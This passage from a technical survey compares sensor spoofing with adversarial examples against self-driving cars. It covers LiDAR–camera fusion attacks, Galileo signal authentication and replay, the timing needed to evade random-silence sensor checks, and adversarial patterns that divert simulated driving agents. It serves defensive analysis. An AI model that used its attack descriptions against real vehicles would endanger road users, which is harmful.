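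The physical evidence is weaker. The team moved false points in front of and behind a real car using a VLP-16, an old LiDAR that later proved unusually easy to spoof, but the sensor and the spoofer stayed still. They also ran Baidu's Apollo on altered recordings of sensor data, and it made an emergency stop for a false object. They replayed Apollo's commands in a simulator, so the vehicle's braking didn't change what the sensors recorded next. The matching rule is clearly flawed, but these tests don't show that someone could exploit it against a moving car.

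*What Would Trojans Do?* tests a defence that tracks objects separately in the LiDAR data and in the camera's 3D estimates, then combines the tracks. With this defence, fewer than 5% of the paper's attacks led to a dangerous outcome, probably because the camera now contributes a rough estimate of distance as well as a direction.

### One object that fools both sensors

The voting rules assume that the attacker falsifies sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues instead designed physical objects that driving software fails to detect with either sensor. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, the method repeatedly adjusts an object's shape and texture, using the camera and LiDAR networks together, until neither detects it.

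Both sensors measure the object correctly, so the number of false sensors, *q*, is zero, and a check for spoofed readings would find nothing wrong. The object is an adversarial example for two learned functions at once, so the remedy is a better detector or one that makes different mistakes. The attacker needs the vehicle's networks, or close copies, to design the object. A simple obstacle check might also detect a solid object in the road without recognising what it is.

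Khan and colleagues report that Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to three sensors, using objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Adding a sensor therefore helps less if an attacker can design one object that interferes with all of them.

Khan and colleagues proposed attacking a camera and LiDAR together with false signals. An infrared laser would project a pedestrian into the camera's view while false LiDAR points appeared in the same place. They simulated the result by pasting a pedestrian from one KITTI image into another, matching the lighting, and adding a cluster of points with the density of a real pedestrian. The software reported the false pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

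This is weak evidence of a fusion vulnerability. The paper shows one result, from a model it calls "PointPillars fusion", but Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars as a LiDAR-only detector. If the paper used the standard version, the pasted image had no influence on the detection. If a system did use both inputs, both would contain a realistic pedestrian in the same place, so it would be correct to report one.

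Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation skips the difficult part, which is producing those inputs with real equipment. Car cameras usually have filters that block most infrared light, and a laser strong enough to get through may overload the pixels. The researchers estimate that the two signals must match in time to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 14 to 70 cm.

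### How often anyone has tested fusion

Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks had been tested against fusion, and Khan and colleagues found a similar gap. Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attacked fusion systems, and some of those interfered with just one sensor. They also complain that researchers often recommend fusion as the answer to a new attack without testing whether it works.

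Published success rates therefore probably overstate the danger to a vehicle with several sensors. Zhang and colleagues give other reasons. Weather and lighting make it hard to place an error precisely. A false object also has to be close to the vehicle to make it brake hard, and close objects have more detail to imitate.

Attackers also have difficulty sustaining an error over time, and not only when they are trying to hide objects. In one attack on software that predicts other vehicles' movements, sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it once.

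A check over time can be weaker than it looks against false objects, though. If a tracker accepts an object after three detections in a row, and an attack works in half of all frames, the attack has only a 12.5% chance of fooling the tracker in any given three consecutive frames. Over ten frames, which is one second for many sensors, the chance of at least one run of three rises to 51%.

Small details of the software can matter as much as the number of sensors. Apollo uses its neural network to predict movement only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for a parked car. Zhang and colleagues point out that a published attack relied on a prediction for a parked car, so it would fail against Apollo.

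Some details of tracking and sensor fusion favour the attacker. The same team switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in a tracker that treats cars and motorcycles separately. The tracker dropped the car's history and started again, so the software briefly had no prediction of where the car was going. In another test, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second before a network combined it with camera images. The network missed a vehicle 10 m ahead, even though the camera images arrived on time. They made both changes directly in the data, so the tests show what such errors would do but not how easily an attacker could cause them.

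Testing fusion properly is expensive because an attack on several sensors needs synchronised equipment, and carmakers rarely let academics examine their fusion software. These obstacles explain why nobody tested the 55 attacks against fusion. Those attacks might fail, as ordinary LiDAR spoofing mostly did, but they might also work after a change as simple as moving the false points into line with a real car.

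## Which defences address which threat

Comparing sensors is one way to protect a vehicle, and other defences act earlier or later on the path from the scene to the brakes. Bulusu argues in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* that no single defence is enough for machines in which software controls physical motion. For example, a monitor that checks whether a program runs its instructions in the right order won't detect a false satellite signal.

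Each defence takes away something that an attacker relies on. In order from the signal to the brakes:

- Signal source: if a signal carries cryptographic proof of its origin, an attacker can't invent a valid one from public specifications.
- Sensor front end: if a sensor varies its own emissions at random, an attacker can't prepare a false echo in advance.
- Raw reading: if software examines the signal before reducing it to points or positions, the attacker can't count on the sensor to discard the evidence.
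- Learned function: better training or design means that the network is less likely to misjudge an accurate or half-finished reading.
- Fused estimate: if the software compares sensors, deceiving one of them is no longer enough.
- Driving decision: with limits on speed and manoeuvres, a short deception is less likely to end in a crash.

The table below separates coherent spoofs from partial spoofs. Partial spoofs are false readings that fit no plausible scene, such as 60 LiDAR points that a network mistakes for a car. The entries are judgements based on the attacks described so far. "None" means the defence wouldn't help even if it worked perfectly.

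| Where the defence acts | Adversarial examples | Partial spoofs | Coherent spoofs | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal source | None | Rejects invented signals | Rejects invented signals but may accept replayed ones | None, and jamming can make authentication fail |
| Sensor front end | None | Reduces the attacker's control | Strong if the attacker can't predict the sensor or react in time | Weak against flooding |
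| Raw reading | Little, because the reading is accurate | Strong if the check covers what the attacker left out | Finds only the attacker's imperfections | Can recover part of the scene |
| Learned function | The main defence | Helps if the network learns the physical invariant that the attack breaks | None | Can't restore lost information |
| Fused estimate | Helps unless every network errs on the same object | Strong if the software looks for disagreement | Helps only if a genuine sensor remains to contradict the false scene | Other sensors can fill the gap |
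| Driving decision | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, unless the attacker wants the car to stop | Limits the harm, but the car may have to stop |

Adversarial training, smoothing and the GhostBusters check for projected signs all defend the learned function. SVF does too, by adding occlusion information to a LiDAR detector, while CARLO checks detections against the raw points. Randomising LiDAR timing acts at the sensor's front end.

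### Proof that a message came from a satellite

Ordinary civilian satellite signals follow public specifications and contain no secret, so an attacker can imitate them. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now adds a cryptographic check called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It protects the navigation message, which contains the orbit and clock data a receiver needs to locate each satellite.

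Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, give the core of the method. Along with the data, Galileo broadcasts a short tag,

tag = trunc(MF(*K*, *m*)),

where *m* combines the data with the time and the satellites' identities, *K* is a secret key, and MF is a function whose output nobody can predict without *K*. The last step, trunc, shortens the result. A Galileo tag has 40 bits, so a random guess has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of being right.

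Galileo publishes each key after using it, usually with a delay of 30 seconds, according to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025). If every receiver contained the secret key instead, somebody would eventually extract it and forge messages. The receiver stores the message and its tag, waits for the key, then recalculates the tag and checks it against the stored one.

Anyone can make valid tags with a key that is already public, so the receiver must check that the key was still secret when the message arrived. If its clock were a minute slow, it might accept a message forged after the key was released. Receivers therefore need an independent clock accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on which tags they use.

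OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a smart tachograph that uses it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). OSNMA suits tachographs, which record a driver's working hours and movements, because these records can tolerate a 30-second delay in the check.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless a certified or otherwise approved system complements it. OSNMA's authentication also comes late for steering, since a car at 50 km/h covers 417 m during a 30-second delay. So a self-driving car can use OSNMA as one piece of evidence, but shouldn't steer by it alone.

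### Why replayed signals can pass

OSNMA authenticates the message but not the range to the satellite. If a genuine message arrives one microsecond late, its tag is still valid, but the measured range is 300 m too long. A clock check with a tolerance of 30 seconds can't detect such a short delay.

An attacker can therefore keep the authentic message and falsify only its timing. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) describes selective delay, in which the attacker rebroadcasts each satellite's signal separately to control the position the receiver calculates. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) cites an earlier replay attack that stayed within the 30-second limit and worked against a receiver with OSNMA.

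OSNMA still makes spoofing harder, because its tags are unpredictable and the attacker has to receive them before sending them on. Fernandez-Hernandez considers it very complicated to spoof a receiver that combines OSNMA with other checks. One obvious check is for the sudden jumps in clock and position that replay tends to cause.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to authenticate the range as well. Satellites encrypt the code whose arrival time the receiver measures. The receiver downloads protected copies of short pieces of this code in advance, then records the signal when those pieces should arrive. When the matching OSNMA key becomes public, the receiver unlocks its copy and checks whether the recording contains the same code at the expected delay. Receivers don't need to store any secret keys for this (European GNSS Service Centre, *Galileo Signal Authentication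 Service underway*, 2025).

On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from these encrypted signals for the first time outside the laboratory. The test used five satellites for two hours. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities jam and spoof satellite navigation. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says validation will follow in 2027, before SAS becomes operational.

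SAS also checks only samples of the signals, and only after the fact. The simulator that Wang, Zhang and colleagues built offers code pieces of 4 to 16 milliseconds, repeated every 100 milliseconds to one second, so the checks would cover between 0.4% and 16% of the time. The final service may use other values. Random timing would make it harder for an attacker to pause the attack during checks.

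Replay remains possible in principle even with SAS, because an attacker who rebroadcasts the whole encrypted signal late is still sending genuine code. The receiver compares the code's delay with the timing of another Galileo signal, but an attacker could pass that check by delaying both equally. Detecting this attack requires an accurate clock, a check on the direction the signals come from, or another sensor.

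### Random challenges for sensors that emit

A satellite can hold a secret key to authenticate its signal, but an object that only reflects a sensor's laser, such as a parked car, can't. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) note in *Sampling Race* that an active sensor can't use ordinary challenge-and-response authentication with the object it measures, because the sensor doesn't know the right response in advance and an attacker can observe the sensor's signal.

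PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, challenges spoofers of active sensors by having the sensor stop emitting at random moments. Real echoes then fade, but a spoofer who doesn't expect the silence keeps transmitting, and the sensor detects a signal that it can't have caused. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents an extended version.

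This works only if the attacker reacts slowly enough. Suppose a sensor can detect objects up to a distance *R*, and the attacker's device is at distance *D*. After the sensor goes silent, echoes from the farthest objects keep arriving for 2*R*/*c*, so the sensor has to tolerate them. The silence takes *D*/*c* to reach the attacker, who needs a time *r* to stop, and the last false signal takes another *D*/*c* to travel back. The attacker escapes detection if

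2*D*/*c* + *r* ≤ 2*R*/*c* + *s*,

where *s* is the extra time the sensor needs to notice a signal.

With *R* = 150 m and *D* = 30 m, the attacker has 0.8 microseconds plus *s*. If the sensor samples only every 10 microseconds, *s* can be much larger than the time the signals spend travelling. Faster sampling reduces *s* but not the 0.8 microseconds.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a medical drop counter, which uses light to count drops in an infusion. They added PyCRA's authentication to it and completely bypassed the check with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no effective general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. Their result shows that PyCRA depends on the attacker reacting too slowly, and that ordinary electronics can react fast enough, although it doesn't show that PyCRA would fail on every sensor.

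When a LiDAR randomizes its pulse timing, an attacker who has to wait for each pulse can't reliably make a fake object appear closer than the attacker's own device, however fast the electronics are. This protection doesn't extend to fake objects that appear farther away than the device.

Random silences also reduce the time a sensor spends measuring, by 1% if it is silent for one millisecond ten times a second. That loss is tolerable, but after an alarm the vehicle still has to estimate its surroundings without the suspect sensor.

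### A signed photograph of a sticker

Signing camera images protects them from later tampering, but it does not protect against an adversarial sticker on a stop sign. Even if a camera signs every image with a secret key that nobody can extract, and any alteration invalidates the signature, an image of the stickered sign will still have a valid signature.

Cryptographically signing camera images does not protect a car against a stop sign altered with an adversarial pattern. The camera records the altered sign accurately and the software confirms that the image is authentic, but the network can still fail to detect the stop sign, in which case the car does not stop.

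This is the converse of the argument that a robust network doesn't stop a coherent spoof. The vehicle needs two things to be true:

- the reading is accurate, so *y* = *h*(*w*);
- the network interprets it correctly, so *f*(*y*) is the right answer for *w*.

Even perfect authentication would verify only where sensor data came from, not whether the model interprets it correctly. In a 2023 simulator study of printed stop signs, the detector missed the sign in 71% of frames under the most effective pairing of attack and detector. A valid signature on every frame would not have changed that figure.

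Authentication could make a network's misinterpretation of an image more dangerous. A signature justifies more trust in the pixels, but not in the network's conclusion about them. If the fusion software trusts authenticated sensors more than others, a wrong interpretation of a signed image may outweigh a correct interpretation of an unsigned radar reading.

A camera's signature proves less about origin than a satellite's. It shows that the image data came from a particular camera, but not that the light came from a real traffic sign, so an image of a projected stop sign would also get a valid signature. With OSNMA, the sender signs the message, but the light reflected from a stop sign carries no signature.

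A digitally signed map that lists the stop sign would help more, because a person or a separate system has already interpreted the sign. The map would miss temporary signs, and the car would have to know its own position to use it.

### Checking before the evidence is gone

Many sensors process their signals heavily before passing them to the driving software. This saves storage and computing time, but it can remove the clearest signs of an attack.

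The earlier limit on any detector, the distance TV(*P*, *Q*) between genuine and attacked readings, makes this precise. For any processing step *g*,

TV(*g*(*P*), *g*(*Q*)) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

Processing sensor data can reduce the difference between genuine and spoofed signals that a detector could use, but never increase it. A detector that receives only the finished point cloud can't use information the LiDAR has already discarded.

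Suppose, for example, that an attacker floods a LiDAR with laser pulses while one of its beams hits a car 20 m away. The LiDAR receives a weak peak at 20 m and strong false peaks at 55 m and 90 m. If it keeps only the strongest peak, it reports 55 m or 90 m, and no later program can recover the true distance. The full waveform, which records how much light arrived at each moment, still contains the peak at 20 m.

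A second beam fired at the same time might hit a wall at 26 m. Its waveform would have the same false peaks at 55 m and 90 m, but its true echo would be in a different place.

Yoshida and colleagues used both kinds of information in PULSAR-Net, their defence against flooding. In simulated attacks with no defence, about 3% of the points in the attacked area were within half a metre of their true distance. Subtracting the pattern shared by five beams raised this to 38%, and the neural network raised it to 86%. Two standard noise filters that work on the finished point cloud couldn't reconstruct any object.

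Given only one beam, the network placed 68% of the points correctly, but an object detector found almost nothing in the result, scoring 0.9 out of 100, compared with 63 for five beams and 70 without an attack. The full waveform is therefore not enough by itself, and the share of correct points can overstate how useful a reconstruction is.

The driving tests used three sequences of 100 frames each, with vehicles moving at up to 30.5 km/h. Yoshida and colleagues didn't analyse how often PULSAR-Net creates false objects during driving. They assume that an attacker can't send different pulses to receivers that measure at the same moment. This seems reasonable, because the attacker would have to aim several beams, each about a millimetre wide, at a moving sensor.

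Processing speed shouldn't be a major obstacle. PULSAR-Net processed nearly 32 frames a second on a high-end graphics card, while perception software typically runs at 10 to 20. To save computing power, Yoshida and colleagues recommend running it only after a separate detector has found an attack. They cite a detector that succeeds at least 90% of the time at cruising speed. If it detects 90% of attacks and PULSAR-Net then recovers 73% of the hidden vehicles, as in the driving tests, the two together would recover about two-thirds of the hidden vehicles.

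Full waveforms might also help detect a whole car spoofed into LiDAR data, though Yoshida and colleagues didn't test this. In the point cloud, each false point replaces the real point behind it, which defeats an occlusion check. The waveform may still contain the weaker echo from the road or wall behind the false car, which a real car would have blocked. Real windows and edges can also return two echoes, so the check would have to consider the whole shape.

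### Limits on what the vehicle will do

When earlier defences fail, the driving software can still limit the damage. A plausibility limit rejects estimates that change faster than they realistically should. If the software accepts at most 0.2 m of unexplained change in position per second, it immediately rejects a sudden jump to the next street. An attacker who stays within this limit can still shift the estimated position by 1.8 m, about half the width of a lane, in nine seconds.

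Such limits can also reject accurate sensor readings. Software that ignores objects that appear too suddenly may ignore a child who runs out from behind a van.

Driving more slowly forces an attacker to sustain the deception for longer. With half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 m from 30 km/h. An attacker must therefore keep a pedestrian hidden from the slower car until the car is less than 9 m away. Lower speed helps against spoofing, stickers and jamming, because the shorter stopping distance doesn't depend on why the car failed to detect the pedestrian.

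The strongest response to an attack is to stop. Yoshida and colleagues suggest slowing down or heading for a safe area, especially on a motorway. That is better than braking in the lane, where the car behind may not stop in time. But the car still needs perception to reach a safe area, which is one reason even a partial reconstruction of the scene is useful.

### A day of false alarms

An alarm that is almost always right can still go off constantly, because a vehicle takes so many readings. Suppose a car drives for eight hours and checks for attacks ten times a second:

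10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 checks.

If a car runs 288,000 checks a day and 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, it gets 288 false alarms a day. Even at a rate of one in a million, it gets a false alarm about every three and a half days. To have only one in 30 days, the rate has to be about one in 8.6 million.

Requiring three alarms in a row may not prevent false stops, because the causes of false alarms tend to persist. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.1% would produce three in a row about once in ten years of daily driving. But if the 288 alarms come in 96 groups of three, each caused by a shiny lorry, the car still stops 96 times. Waiting for two more readings also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels nearly 3 m at 50 km/h.

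Attacks are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false even with a very good detector. Suppose a car is attacked on one day in 10,000, and its detector catches every attack but also raises one false alarm every 30 days. The detector will then raise about 333 false alarms for every real attack. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 33 false alarms a day. If every alarm caused an emergency stop, the defence could easily do more harm than the attacks.

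### Alarms that an attacker wants

These calculations assume that false alarms are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. An attacker who wants to block a road doesn't have to make a car detect a false obstacle if a suspicious signal is enough to stop it.

Jamming alone can make satellite authentication fail. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded jamming in eastern Estonia. Their abstract, reproduced in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), reports that the receiver kept tracking satellites, but OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service, failed for some of them even though nobody was spoofing. If a car treated every failed authentication as an attack and stopped, an ordinary jammer could stop every such car in range.

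It is usually better for the car to ignore satellite positions for a while and continue with its other sensors than to stop in traffic. This still helps the attacker, because the car has one fewer source to contradict a false scene. LiDARs have a similar weakness, because radio interference can trigger their fault protection and turn them off.

Attackers can also exploit cautious planning rules that work well with real cars. A false car close ahead is hard to create, so Zhang and colleagues consider it more feasible to create a moving one at medium range, because the prediction software may then forecast a collision and make the vehicle brake hard.

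A sensible design matches the response to the strength of the evidence that something is wrong and to the harm a mistaken response could cause. The car might give GNSS less weight after one failed authentication, slow down when two sensors disagree, and stop if it loses its view of the road ahead. Attackers could still slow the car, but they would need to do more to make it stop.

### How official texts treat the two threats

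Official documents don't separate the two threats consistently. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the EU, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues show a sticker-like change that makes a network classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". They call this "class spoofing", but no sensor receives a counterfeit signal, so in the terms used here it is an adversarial example. Their advice to keep testing models and data throughout a vehicle's life suits this attack, but it wouldn't stop false satellite signals.

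The version of UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, that took effect in 2021 gives false GNSS messages as an example of spoofing. The matching measure is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. This check would not catch an adversarial sticker, because the camera's image of it would be authentic and unaltered.

The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, is organised around the model, so it has a category for adversarial examples but no obvious place for a spoofed satellite signal that involves no model. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, mainly prescribes how manufacturers should analyse and manage risks, so whether they separate spoofing from adversarial examples depends largely on their own analysis.

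A manufacturer could test its networks against stickers and authenticate its messages without ever testing whether a laser can make its LiDAR detect a car that isn't there.

### How to word a security claim

The claim that a system is "resistant to spoofing" is too vague to test. Descriptions of Galileo's authentication services, OSNMA and SAS, show how much the wording matters. An ESA engineer says that with both services, "users will know they can trust the position their device is showing". The European Union's service definition, which is much more useful to a car designer, states that neither service can by itself guarantee an authentic position, because the result also depends on the receiver.

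A useful claim specifies what the attacker can do, which sensors the vehicle uses, how long the attack lasts and what counts as a failure. It should also give the false-alarm rate, since a car that never moves resists nearly every attack. A claim about LiDAR spoofing might read:

> The car has one LiDAR with random pulse timing and two cameras. The attacker has one roadside laser, can't predict the pulses and doesn't alter the camera images. During attacks lasting up to ten seconds, the car brakes for a nonexistent obstacle in fewer than 1% of approaches at 30 to 60 km/h. Without an attack, its checks cause at most one unnecessary stop per 1,000 hours.

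Testers can check the "fewer than 1%" claim by running about 300 independent approaches. If no attack succeeds, the results support the claim with 95% confidence, at least for the attacks they tried. The claim doesn't cover an attacker who learns to predict the pulses, a second laser that hides a real car, or a sticker on a stop sign.

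## End-to-end learned driving under both threats

An end-to-end driving model may be more exposed to spoofing than a modular stack, because most checks on driving software need readable outputs, such as a detected car or an estimated position, and an end-to-end model may not produce any. This depends a lot on the design, and the designs on the road in late 2026 differ in both their sensors and their outputs.

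### What current systems take in and put out

Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, LiDAR and radar. Waymo describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that merges data from all three over time and outputs objects and internal features. Alongside it, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini uses camera data to handle rare situations, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, map the road and propose paths. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists the vehicle's own history as an input, and Waymo treats its detailed maps as another.

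Tesla's self-driving features use cameras on the front, rear and sides of the car, according to *About Self-Driving*, a page of the Model S owner's manual. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has said that the self-driving network also takes in navigation maps and data on the car's motion, according to the trade news site Teslarati. Engineers can have the network output readable results such as objects, signs and 3D occupancy (which parts of the surrounding space are filled). But these outputs don't drive the car, according to a summary by Merritt, who writes about Tesla. This is important for security, although the evidence is second-hand.

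Nvidia's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which produces driving actions from images and text. In its DRIVE AV software, Nvidia runs Alpamayo alongside a separate, safety-certified perception and planning stack. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* adds that the full system includes a "policy and safety evaluator".

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that the language-model part of Waymo's system closely resembles what Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe. Waymo's main addition is a sensor fusion encoder. The label "end-to-end" is therefore a poor guide to a system's security, which depends more on which sensors feed the model and whether any readable output affects the driving.

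### Whether end-to-end driving is more exposed

Waymo warns about "black box failures" in models that go straight from pixels to steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, and its warning is about mistakes in general, not attacks. An argument that these models are especially vulnerable to spoofing needs more specific claims about what they compute and how they learn.

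Some argue that an end-to-end model offers fewer intermediate physical quantities to check than a modular system does. A monitor can compare "car, stationary, 20 m ahead" with a radar reading, but it can't easily do the same with thousands of internal numbers.

However, many current models, including Waymo's, do output such quantities. With any kind of driving network, a monitor can also use the raw readings to test whether LiDAR points line up with anything in the camera image.

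Extra outputs protect a car only if a monitor compares them with the planned path and the attack makes the two disagree. If an adversarial pattern bends the path towards a parked van but leaves the occupancy output intact, the monitor will detect that the path runs through occupied space and can reject it. If the occupancy output is used only for debugging, no such check takes place. A coherent spoof makes the path and the occupancy output fit the same false scene, so comparing them does not reveal the attack.

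The training data may be a weakness too. When the sensors work properly, the camera and the LiDAR nearly always agree about whether something is in the lane, so the training data contains few examples of what to do when they disagree. The model will still produce a path from contradictory readings, but it has had little training in choosing a sensible one.

Engineers can create the missing examples of sensor disagreement by deleting a real car's LiDAR points from recorded drives or by adding false ones. Waymo's simulator already generates camera and LiDAR data from a description of a scene, so it could presumably give each sensor a different scene. Fog, glare and dirt also produce some disagreements naturally. It is hard to choose the correct response to train for, because a car that only the LiDAR detects might be a spoof or a dark car that the camera missed at night. The network can still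 learn to slow down when the sensors disagree, which is better than not training it for these cases.

Learned fusion may rely mainly on one sensor. Training rewards good driving regardless of how evenly the network uses its inputs, so if one sensor is enough for nearly all the training examples, the network gains little from learning to use the others.

Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) give some evidence of this in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They attacked DAL, a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR, and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 1. When they attacked only the camera images, the score for cars was 0.20. When they also altered the LiDAR data, it fell to 0.00. They give no score for DAL without an attack, but the score of a related camera-only detector fell from 0.22 to 0.00 under a camera attack.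 The LiDAR therefore seems to have kept DAL working when only the camera was attacked. They report no attack on the LiDAR alone, which would have shown how much DAL depended on it.

Relying too heavily on one sensor isn't unique to end-to-end driving. DAL is a detector rather than a driving model, and modular software that combines cameras with LiDAR has shown the same imbalance. Training on both sensors together might even help. False LiDAR points placed in line with a real car fooled modular systems partly because their matching rule compared only directions. A jointly trained network could plausibly also learn how large a car should look at a given distance, or what it should block from view, without a hand-written rule, but this would need testing.

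Engineers can, however, read a fixed LiDAR weight of 90% in modular code, while in a trained network they have to measure it, for example by giving each sensor a different scene and recording which one the path follows. The exposure argument therefore supports only the conclusion that end-to-end models are harder to check, and more exposed if nobody adds the checks. It doesn't show that a modular stack with the same sensors would reject a spoof that an end-to-end model accepts.

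### Blur, interference and ghost objects

Experiments on complete driving agents could in principle settle this. The best ones are closed-loop, so each output moves the simulated vehicle and changes what its sensors record next. The four studies below all ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Apart from SimLingo, a vision-language-action model from 2025, the agents date from 2021 to 2023. The success rates are therefore mostly outdated, but the failures and what stopped them are still informative.

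Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine cameras with LiDAR. They drove each along a single 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic and altered only the camera images, in three ways:

- Blur imitated the effect of sound on a camera's image stabiliser.
- Coloured strips imitated electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits.
- Small digital changes, of at most four or eight brightness steps per pixel, added "ghost" objects.

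The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

| Agent and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
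| Transfuser, ghosts (4 steps) | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, ghosts (8 steps) | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, strong interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, ghosts (8 steps) | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, strong interference | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Constant camera blur reduced Transfuser's score by more than 99%, and the vehicle left its lane even though its LiDAR was working normally. A working second sensor doesn't guarantee safe driving if the model also depends on the first.

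The smaller differences in the table mean much less. One collision with another vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60, and running one red light lowers it to 70. Transfuser did better when interference hit every fourth frame than when it hit every eleventh, and Interfuser did better under some attacks than under none. With only one route, the score seems to depend heavily on whether a bad frame happens to coincide with a red light or a car pulling out.

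The blur and the strips are signal interference, closer to jamming than to spoofing, while the ghosts are digital adversarial examples. None of them creates a coherent false scene, because the LiDAR still detected the real road. The experiment therefore can't show how either agent would respond to a false car that appeared consistently across all its sensors.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. But zero false alarms in 1,780 samples is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, or about two a minute at 20 frames a second. The detector had also trained on the same three attacks used in the test. A false scene that stayed consistent across the cameras would leave it few inconsistencies to detect.

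### When the rest of the agent overrules the network

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested printed patterns on the driving agents TCP, NEAT and Rails. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's network but not the rules and controllers around it, and could not alter GPS or LiDAR data.

Patterns designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three agents. Against TCP, they stopped it in each of three trials, while a pattern of random noise had no effect. The first version of the patterns, which did not account for the simulator's lighting, also failed.

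Steering was much harder to attack. The patterns bent the path that TCP's network proposed, but the steering command barely changed. If the proposed path points too far from the next GPS target on the route, TCP discards it and steers towards the target. The vehicle left its lane only when the team switched this rule off. NEAT resisted even without its rule, probably because the controller that turns its path into steering commands smoothed out the error. On TCP, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

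These patterns are adversarial examples because the camera recorded them accurately and the error occurred in the network. The results show that attacking a network is different from attacking a vehicle, but they don't cover false sensor readings. The rule that protected TCP works only if the GPS position is correct, and a spoofer could try to use the rule to steer the vehicle by faking that position.

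A later attack was more successful against TCP. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker's vehicle that drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. The screen shows patterns that influence the victim's steering and change according to how the victim responds. The aim is to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash.

Of 39 planned diversions, 34 succeeded against each of the two agents, SimLingo and TCP. Diversions succeeded less often on longer routes because the victim kept trying to return to its own route. Across both agents, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded on routes with one junction, compared with 20 of 26 on routes with three. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful diversions of TCP from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. It was less effective than this drop implies, because in four of the five failed diversions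 the victim had already followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why TCP resisted one attack and not the other. A pattern on the road is in view for a few seconds, whereas the screen stays in front of the camera and adapts. The attacker using the screen also steered the victim along real roads rather than out of its lane. The two teams ran different versions of TCP, and it isn't clear that the GPS rule worked the same way in both. Neither result shows whether TCP is secure in general.

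The diversion is also an adversarial example rather than a spoof, because the screen is really there and the camera records it correctly. Both agents steer by cameras, so the simulation can't show whether LiDAR would have helped, though I wouldn't expect a distance sensor to detect a misleading pattern on a real car. Comparing the vehicle's turns with its planned route should reveal the diversion quickly. In the physical test, a small model car indoors followed the screen's left and right patterns although it was programmed to go straight. This supports the idea that the effect persists with a real camera, but the test conditions were very different from those of a robotaxi in traffic.

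### Small errors that build up, or just stop the car

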